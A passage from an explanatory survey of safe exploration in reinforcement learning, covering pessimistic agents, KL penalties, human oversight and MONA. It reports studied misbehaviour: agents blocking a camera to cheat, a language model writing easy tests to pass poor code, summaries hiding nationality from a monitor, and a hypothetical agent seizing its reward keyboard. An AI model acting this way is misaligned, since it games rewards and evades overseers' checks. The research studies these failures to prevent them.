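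1. Rank the models by weight and take them from the top until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1.
2. For each policy, find its value in each of these top models and keep the lowest.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

As a formula, the agent follows

π^β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M^β} V_ν^π,

where M^β is the set of top models and V_ν^π is the value of policy π in model ν, on a scale from 0 to 1.

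Suppose a hoist agent has only ever used settings up to 7 and believes in three models.

| Model | Weight | Value of setting 7 | Value of setting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

If β is 0.8, models A and B are enough, because their weights add up to 0.9. Setting 10 is worth 1 in both, so the agent chooses it. If β is 0.95, the agent must also include model C. The lowest value of setting 10 is then 0, so the agent stays at 7. Model C is the correct one for the hoist in the earlier examples, so the agent with β at 0.8 would drop the load.

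A moderate β can make an agent more reckless than one that averages over its models. If setting 10 were worth 0.75 in models A and B, its average value would be 0.675, and an averaging agent would stay at 7. An agent with β at 0.8 would choose 10, because it ignores model C. The method is cautious only if β is high enough to include the models that predict disaster.

### Leaving new actions to a mentor

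A very pessimistic agent has no reason to try anything new, so it might never learn to do its task well. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it defer to a mentor, who chooses the action. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were correct. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if the worst-case value of everything it could do is zero.

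In the example with β at 0.95, the agent's worst-case value is 0.7. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would choose setting 10, and that the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent has a 90% chance of drawing model A or B, and under either model the mentor's value is 1, which is 0.3 above the agent's worst-case value. The random amount is below 0.3 in 15% of cases, so the agent defers with probability 13.5%.

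Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes. For a stronger guarantee, that it eventually does as well as the best possible policy, the agent would have to take risks that no safe agent could take.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. It could be a dropped load or a failure that no designer has thought of. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time in its whole lifetime:

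1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the agent's initial weight for the true world-model μ. The number c_E depends on the event.

The proof uses a twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever. On the hoist, one twin predicts zero reward forever after the first lift at setting 10. It predicts lifts at other settings as well as the true model does, so those lifts leave its weight at c_E times the true model's. As long as the twin is among the top models, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, leaves the choice to the mentor.

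The required β can be extremely close to 1. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so the agent gives the true model more weight by the time it takes over. Events that take a longer program to describe generally have a smaller c_E, so no single β protects equally well against all of them.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one and all the necessary twins, so a program of limited complexity must be able to detect E. Real rewards must always stay slightly above zero, or the agent might defer forever. Designers must also trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe.

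The agent can't run on real computers unless its set of models is very simple, because updating and comparing a rich set would take too much computation. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as a guide for practical approximations.

Part of Cohen and Hutter's motivation is an informal argument about an agent whose reward is a number typed at a keyboard. An agent that averages over its models might see a benefit in seizing the keyboard to find out whether this increases its reward. A pessimistic agent would also consider a model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In that model, seizing the keyboard earns little reward, so the agent has no reason to try.

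### Precedents accumulate

Pessimism restricts the agent's actions more than its knowledge. In the example with three models, the agent has never used setting 10 but assigns a probability of 0.9 to that setting being worth 1. If someone lowered β from 0.95 to 0.8, the agent would act on that forecast without learning anything more.

The agent also keeps improving its world-model. Cohen and Hutter proved that all the top models eventually predict the results of the agent's actual behaviour correctly. Their predictions can still differ for actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes, which is why the twins remain among them.

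Every new action by the mentor sets a precedent. Suppose someone reinforces the hoist, and the mentor then lifts at setting 10 and earns 1. That result refutes model C, so even the agent with β at 0.95 will now choose setting 10. If the load had fallen instead, only model C would have remained, and the agent would have avoided setting 10 because it knew the load would fall. The theorem protects only against the first occurrence of an event, so a mentor who takes a risk without harm can lead the agent to repeat it.

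The agent can also differ from the mentor in how often it takes each of the mentor's actions. In another example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0.5. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. As β approaches 1, though, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

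### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a more practical limit on novelty. They first train a model to imitate text written by people, then use reinforcement learning to improve it, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of distance between a new policy π and a base policy b is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ b) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / b(a) ),

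where the sum runs over all actions and the unit is the nat. If the base policy takes an action once in a thousand times and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes an action, any use of it makes the divergence infinite.

This would be a strict limit if the base policy were the trusted policy. In practice, the base policy is a learned imitation of it, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the limit can then fail. Suppose a careful hoist operator never uses setting 10, but the imitation is uncertain about this and gives the setting a probability of 1%. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the operator, because the agent uses setting 10 about once in a hundred lifts.

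An agent that uses setting 10 on every lift incurs most of its penalty for the switch to that setting. An imitation that predicts each action from the actions before it will soon assign setting 10 a high probability after several uses in a row, so later lifts add little. The total for 50 lifts is therefore less than the 230 nats it would be if every lift added 4.6 nats.

The formal argument uses an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every possible program for the operator's behaviour, with more weight for shorter programs. For any simple event that hasn't happened yet, such as the first lift of a new year, each program that fits the operator's record has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward. The record can't rule out this variant, because the two programs differ only after the event. If the addition takes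 20 bits, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent that makes the same switch therefore diverges from the imitator by a total of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

The longer program is much like the twin that protects Cohen and Hutter's agent. A pessimistic agent avoids an unprecedented event because one model consistent with past data predicts disaster, but an agent with a KL penalty can exploit such an event because, under one model of the operator that is also consistent with past data, almost any action is plausible afterwards.

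More data hardly helps the ideal imitator. As the record grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex extremely slowly, so the divergence that designers can safely allow increases just as slowly.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation with a copy of Mixtral, which played the student. A second model rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and higher ratings gave the agent more reward. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

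With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to do the same. The first few empty messages used much of the allowance, and further silence then added little to the divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep ignoring a student this way in even that small a share of real conversations.

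GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model above the 20-nat agent in 89% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent in 85%. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without increasing the allowance, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. The divergence per token had fallen, so a low divergence per token does not rule out a large change in behaviour.

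The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to a simple, unusual behaviour with little penalty. It doesn't test the prediction that switching would earn nearly the highest possible reward in general. The silent teacher was unhelpful but not dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full effect.

It is still difficult to choose the strength of a KL penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) explains that removing the penalty often leads to incoherent text, while keeping it can stop a model from reaching the best policy. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that developers typically use very small penalties, and that a very large one discourages all changes equally, including useful ones. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a penalty weak enough to allow substantial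 improvement also allows large deviations that make the best responses less likely.

A large divergence isn't always a bad sign. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied pessimism to the reward instead of the policy. They trained a reward model to give low scores to responses it might be overrating, then used it without a KL penalty. When the reward model's scores were used to pick the best of several summaries from a language model, pessimistic training raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Further training against the pessimistic reward produced a policy that was far from the original data but still wrote good summaries.

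### A more cautious imitation

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitation with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives setting 8 a probability of 0.9 and setting 10 a probability of 0.1, while another gives setting 8 a probability of 1. The pessimistic imitation gives 0.9 to setting 8 and 0 to setting 10. The agent asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

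If the true model of the trusted policy is in the set, the imitation never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does, so any limit on divergence from the imitation is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". With suitable settings, the true model stays in the set with high probability, and requests for help become rare over time.

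Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitation efficiently for a large language model. Training several models and comparing their predictions might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility. Relying on such an imitation may also prevent an agent from discovering good strategies that no person would use.

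### Learning beyond a cautious starting policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* offers a practical method that combines pessimism with a safe fallback. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a conservative policy, which designers can train in a simulator or on old data. The agent proposes its own actions but hands control to the conservative policy when the risk becomes too high. It takes a proposed action only if

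(cost so far) + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d,

where d is the cost budget for the episode. Q(s, a) is a cautious estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and the conservative policy acts from then on. The estimate includes an extra charge wherever the world-model is uncertain. Ignoring the discount γ^t, an agent with a budget of 25 that has already incurred a cost of 10 can take an action with an estimate of 12, but not one with an estimate of 16.

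The agent trains in its learned world-model. A simulated episode ends when the conservative policy would take over, and the agent then receives, as reward, a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would get. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that gets more reward than the conservative policy. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its world-model is uncertain. Real data from those situations reduce the penalty for uncertainty, so the agent can go further before it has to hand over control.

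With high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget, and its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof requires a well-calibrated world model, smooth dynamics, and a conservative policy that, from any state, has a future cost no higher than that of the best safe policy. The last condition is demanding because the agent may hand over control in a state that the conservative policy would never have reached by itself.

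In five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the conservative policy was trained on, SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the limit every time. It also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car always stayed within its limit and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the conservative policy.

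In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) also use a safe policy to regulate a new one, but they don't assume that designers have chosen the right kind of model. They use data from the safe policy to calculate how far the new policy can depart from it without exceeding a risk level that the user sets. They tested the method on tasks that included answering questions and designing biological molecules.

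Pessimism leads Cohen and Hutter's agent to leave the first use of an unfamiliar action to the mentor. A SOOPER agent instead uses pessimism to find unfamiliar actions that it judges safe enough to try, so it steadily learns more about its actuators and relies less on the policy it started with.

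## What happens when a person must approve or correct new actions?

A person can stop a dangerous action that no designer thought to include in a shield's model, if they recognise the danger in time. Supervising an agent this way takes a lot of attention, so most researchers in this area try to train agents that learn enough from people to need less and less help.

### Four ways to involve a person

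An operator standing next to the hoist could check every setting the agent requests and replace a 9 or 10 with an 8. The operator could also take over the controls when the agent gets into trouble and hand them back afterwards. Or the agent could decide when to call the operator, who would be free to do other work in between. The operator could also judge each step of a plan before anyone sees its results, and the agent would receive this judgement as its reward.

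These arrangements differ in who must notice danger and how. An operator who blocks actions or takes over must see the danger coming, an agent that asks for help must recognise that its situation is unfamiliar, and an operator who judges plans must predict where each step leads.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested blocking on agents learning three Atari games. They chose one event in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Changing the action at the last moment could prevent any of these, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

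The experiment had three stages:

1. For about four hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and checked every action the agent proposed. If an action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block an action even on fairly weak evidence of danger, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a blocked safe action.
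3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't been trained with, including one that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

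Some other agents received the penalties but were free to carry out the catastrophic actions, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues tested a fully trained Pong agent with the Blocker on. It still attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of games. When they switched off its learning and made it always choose its top-rated action, the attempts stopped. While the agent was still learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. As with a cost critic, the agent could regain that knowledge only by causing new harm.

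### Why rare misses matter

A blocker that misses one in 1,000 unsafe proposals lets through about ten in 10,000, and the chance that it lets through at least one is over 99.99%. For that chance to be 1%, it could miss only about one in a million. The improved Road Runner agent would still die about 100 times in a million frames at its rate of one death per 10,000.

These figures assume that misses are random, which is too optimistic if the agent can benefit from them. In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment gets to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker failed to prevent deaths there, presumably because this position looked different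 from the Blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. But someone had to notice the failure first, and in a real task the deaths would already have happened by then.

### The cost in human time

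The time a person must spend overseeing the agent is roughly

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time needed to check one action, N is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of actions the person has to check for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to 4.4 hours.

Oversight took little human time in this case because a beginner at Pong often proposes catastrophic actions. After the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing it would take a person at least a year.

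One proposal is to call the person back only when the agent is about to enter an unfamiliar region. The system that decides when to call must then never overlook a new danger. Having a person block actions also doesn't suit tasks that move too fast for a person to react and can't be slowed down.

### Taking over a robot's controls

Some robots now learn fast enough for a person to supervise all their training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator can take control of a robot arm at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick. The system learns from these corrections, from 20 to 30 demonstrations and from the robot's own attempts. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, robots succeeded almost every time at most of the tasks, which included assembling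 parts of a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. In addition to the operator's supervision, a low-level controller made the arm safe enough to explore with random actions.

A takeover shows the agent both what to do and what to avoid. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used this to train robots without any reward. Whenever a person takes over, their method adjusts the agent's value estimates Q to reduce

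(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²,

where a_h is the person's action and a_n is the action the agent wanted. If the hoist agent requests 10 and the operator lifts at 8, the value of 8 moves towards 1 and the value of 10 towards −1. The method also uses the steps without a takeover, to learn which actions lead towards situations with high or low values. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned their tasks, which were following a person and moving forward without collisions, within 15 minutes.

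Later methods get more training information from each takeover. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward and trains the policy directly on the operator's actions. *ReF-HIL* (2026) reports both how often the robot succeeds with no human help and the share of steps that a person controlled.

Other researchers are automating the operator's job. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that HIL-SERL needs a person throughout training. Its system, AutoSERL, intervenes automatically in the kinds of situation where a person used to step in, such as when the robot might hit an obstacle or get stuck.

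In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a second agent to decide what controls the robot. This agent can leave control with the learning policy, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program that combines ready-made movements. It receives a small penalty for using either kind of assistance. At regular intervals the learning policy has to work without assistance, and these periods get longer if the policy does well.

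On five real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, this system succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. Some form of intervention was still active for 56.04% of this system's training steps, so people did less mostly because automatic help replaced theirs. As the robot improved at one task, moving a ring, the learning policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%.

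These results are better evidence about human labour than about safety, because Lin and colleagues measured task success and human-controlled steps, not accidents. They also kept the human override, which operators used mostly early in training, when the robot could still get into unsafe states.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An agent that can tell when it needs help doesn't require constant supervision. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved that asking for help only when needed can work even in environments with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get.

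Kosoy's agent can delegate any step to an advisor, who picks an action while the agent watches the choice and its result. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small chance of taking the best action. The agent begins with a list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
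2. Before each action, check whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking it. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities after each step, and drop any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.

Suppose the hoist agent has two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, settings above 8 drop the load, and in the second, every setting is safe. In both, the advisor picks at random among the safe settings. An agent that draws the second hypothesis wants to lift at 10, but under the first the advisor would never do that, so the agent delegates. If every setting were safe, the advisor would choose 8 or below 80% of the time. After 21 delegated lifts with no 9 or 10, the second hypothesis has a probability below 1%. If the agent drops hypotheses below 1%, it has now learned from the advisor's choices to avoid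 9 and 10, and it uses 8 without asking.

Kosoy also proved limits on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy and how often it delegates. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on lost reward grows only 1,000-fold, and the number of delegations grows about 10-fold. An agent can therefore end up doing much better than an advisor who rarely picks the best action. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the hypotheses must include the true one.

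### Recognising unfamiliar situations

In most real tasks, an agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that must judge which situations are similar enough to ones it has already asked about. The agent aims to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

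The main assumption is local generalisation. If p(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation s, and m(s) is the action the mentor would take, then for any two situations

| p(s, m(s)) − p(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

This resembles Lipschitz continuity, except that L limits how quickly the mentor's advice gets worse as situations become less similar. Suppose a mentor has lifted a 50 kg crate at setting 6 and the next crate weighs 52 kg. If L is 0.0001 per kilogram, reusing setting 6 raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.0002 compared with asking the mentor again.

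This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is more than a distance ε from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it follows its own prediction, though it sometimes asks anyway to improve its predictions.

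The proof that this works has three parts:

1. **Learning from fewer answers.** Start with a learner that sees the mentor's answer at every step and makes few mistakes. If it sees only a random k answers out of T steps, the bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of T/k. Ten mistakes in 1,000 answered steps become at most about 100 in 10,000 steps.
2. **Making each mistake cheap.** The agent acts alone only if the mentor has chosen the same action within a distance ε. By local generalisation, each mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk. A smaller ε means more questions, but the number stays limited because each answer also covers the situations around it.
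3. **From safety to reward.** The agent can lose reward by acting worse than the mentor in its present situation, or because its earlier actions led to worse situations. The bound on risk also limits how far the agent's chances of reaching any situation can drift from the mentor's. If R is that bound, the total loss over T steps is at most (T + 1)R.

As T grows, R shrinks towards zero, so the total loss grows more slowly than time. The number of questions does too, and both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, and ignoring constants, the agent asks on 10% of 10,000 steps but only 1% of 100 million. With ten features, it still asks on about 43% of 100 million steps, so a robot with a camera, whose images have many features, would hardly benefit.

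The method also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. Their agent matches its mentor instead of the best possible policy, so it will be reckless if its mentor is.

### Rewarding steps that a person approves

A person who checks actions one at a time can miss a harmful strategy whose individual steps look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by changing what the agent learns from. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of maximising its total reward over time, a MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

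r(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

One of the three experiments used a small grid where the agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera, then scoring with both boxes. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera because doing so leads to a second point later. A MONA agent loses 0.01 points for that move and gets no approval for it, since it doesn't help with the overseer's plan. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the move is the start of a cheat.

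Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data released with the original experiment. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games. The MONA agent cheated in none and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor code that passed them. MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

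In the other, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan using only its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary agents learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA agents didn't. The ordinary agents also did this in a run where a coding mistake rewarded mentions of nationality, so they may not have learned it to evade the monitor that was meant to penalise them.

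MONA depends on the overseer not using real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the agent went back to hiding nationality. An overseer who relied on a prediction market could have the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

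The method doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. An agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. It also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder.

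Human judgements are expensive, so Heath tried replacing the overseer with a learned model. The best agent never cheated but completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval would stay safe in a fully trained agent.

### What the agent learns from each answer

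An agent can learn from an operator's response about an action it hasn't tried. The table shows what the hoist agent can learn when it is considering using setting 10.

| Arrangement | What happens | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking with a penalty | The operator lifts at 8 instead | Requesting 10 is bad |
| Takeover | The operator lifts at 8 for a while | 8 is better than 10, and how to carry on from there |
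| Delegation to Kosoy's advisor | The advisor picks a setting and the agent sees the result | Evidence about which settings are safe |
| Approval | The operator gives 10 a low score | The operator expects 10 to turn out badly |

None of these responses includes the information that the load would fall. Kosoy's agent can infer this because its hypotheses describe both the environment and the advisor. The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues never observes its reward and learns only what the mentor would do. Like any agent that copies a person, it may act skillfully without being able to predict the effects of its actions.

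Approval limits an agent's incentives more than its knowledge. In the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA agents also tried multi-step cheats during training but had no incentive to continue. The researchers note that an agent might know how to cheat undetectably and still have no incentive to do it. If developers later trained such an agent on real outcomes, that incentive would return.

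People can keep an agent's early trials within what they understand, but researchers usually count it as success when the agent no longer needs human oversight. Plaut and colleagues want their agent to become "self-sufficient", and Peng and colleagues aim for a policy that minimises human intervention. By contrast, the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues never switches off, but its human teacher leaves after about four hours. From then on, a network trained on the agent's early behaviour judges any new action the agent tries.

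## Can an agent work out what an action does without trying it?

An agent can often predict the effects of an action it has never taken, because the actions it has taken give it evidence about the others. How much it can predict depends on both the evidence and the assumptions it applies.

### The same readings under different assumptions

Suppose the hoist agent has lifted at settings 1 to 7 and read the safety margin each time. The readings fall from 7 to 1 in equal steps. An agent that fits a straight line to them predicts a margin of −1 at setting 9 and −2 at setting 10, and both predictions are correct. An agent that assumes only a Lipschitz constant of 2 has to allow for a change of up to 2 per setting. Setting 10 is three steps above setting 7, so this agent can infer only that the margin there is between −5 and 7.

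| What the agent assumes | Predicted margin at setting 10 |
|---|---|
| The margin follows a straight line | −2 |
| It changes by at most 1 per setting | −2 to 4 |
| It changes by at most 2 per setting | −5 to 7 |
| Nothing | Anything |

The load falls when the margin is negative. After seven lifts, the straight-line agent can predict the outcome at all ten settings. With the same seven readings, the agent that assumes a constant of 2 can't tell whether the load would fall at 8, 9 or 10, so it scores only seven out of ten.

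The straight-line agent can also be confidently wrong. Suppose a hidden gear engages at setting 9 and makes the hoist strong enough to lift safely at 9 and 10. The readings from 1 to 7 would be the same, so the agent would still predict a dropped load. No lower setting reveals the gear, so the agent has to try setting 9 or learn about the gear in some other way.

Designers therefore can't tell what an agent doesn't know from a list of the actions it has tried. The assumption is explicit in these examples, but a neural network's assumptions come from its architecture and earlier training, and nobody writes them down. To find out what the agent knows, designers would have to test what it predicts the forbidden actions would do.

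### Practising on something similar

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action from a harmless one that works the same way. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The paper's algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), is designed to use this kind of transfer.

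The designers give the agent a starting set of safe actions and two functions. One function, α, matches the outcomes of one action with the equivalent outcomes of another, so that being two metres along the practice rope corresponds to being two metres along the real one. The other, Δ, limits how much the probabilities of matching outcomes can differ:

Σ | T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′)) | ≤ Δ,

where T is the probability of a next state, and the sum runs over every state s′ that could follow action a in state s. The pair (s̃, ã) is the state and action used for comparison. If Δ is 0, the two ropes behave identically.

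The agent also needs to know τ, the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have. Suppose τ is 0.04 and Δ is 0.01. If a step never causes a fall on the practice rope, its probability of causing one on the real rope is at most 0.01. But nothing that can happen has a probability below 0.04, so the step can't cause a fall on the real rope either. The agent has to repeat the step many times on the practice rope before it can be confident that the step never causes a fall there.

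ASE plans the best route to its goal under optimistic assumptions. If it can't yet certify that route as safe, it practises the safe actions that would help certify it and mostly ignores the rest. Roderick and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action and eventually does almost as well as the best safe policy. The proof requires that the analogies are correct and that every unfamiliar action on the way back from a new action has a close match in the current safe set.

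In a simulated grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells, ASE never entered an unsafe state. Three learners without safety rules entered 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states on average, even though they used the same analogies to learn faster. ASE also entered none in a platform game, where the other three averaged between 83 and 768.

A training hoist that lifts each load a few centimetres above a mat would be the equivalent of a practice rope. An agent that can't use settings 9 and 10 on the real hoist could learn what they do by using them there. To keep the agent ignorant, designers would have to block every harmless action that works like the dangerous one, including any they haven't noticed. An agent that finds its own analogies might also pick a bad one, such as a training hoist with a stronger motor.

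### Watching, reading and being refused

An agent can learn what an actuator does by watching someone else use it. If a person drops a load at setting 9 on an identical hoist, the agent can learn as much about the outcome as it would from dropping the load itself. A careful operator's choices are also evidence, as they are for Kosoy's agent.

Records and instructions can describe actions that nobody will demonstrate. An accident report, for example, might give the setting, the weight of the load and the part that broke.

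An agent can also learn from the actions a shield blocks. Suppose a shield blocks settings above 8 for a 50 kg load, above 6 for 100 kg and above 4 for 150 kg. The agent can work out that each extra 25 kg lowers the limit by one setting, and predict a limit of 2 for 200 kg. It might also guess that too much power breaks the cable under a heavy load, although a rule for saving electricity could produce the same pattern. Similarly, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model that correctly refuses to reveal a secret still gives away some information about it through its harmless outputs.

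### Inferring facts that nobody stated

Language models can sometimes infer a fact from scattered evidence even after every direct statement of it has been removed. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five unnamed places, such as "City 50337", which was Paris. Each place had about 5,000 examples. None of the known cities was within 2,000 km of the place it was paired with, and the distances contained some random error.

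The researchers then asked the model to name each city, without showing it the distances again or letting it reason in writing. It was right 56% of the time. When asked to pick a typical local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 57%.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5 was trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, but never on their definitions. It could then write correct definitions for most of them, though it struggled with more complicated ones that combined multiplication and addition. A definition applies to every input, so a model that has found one can also predict outputs for inputs far outside its training examples.

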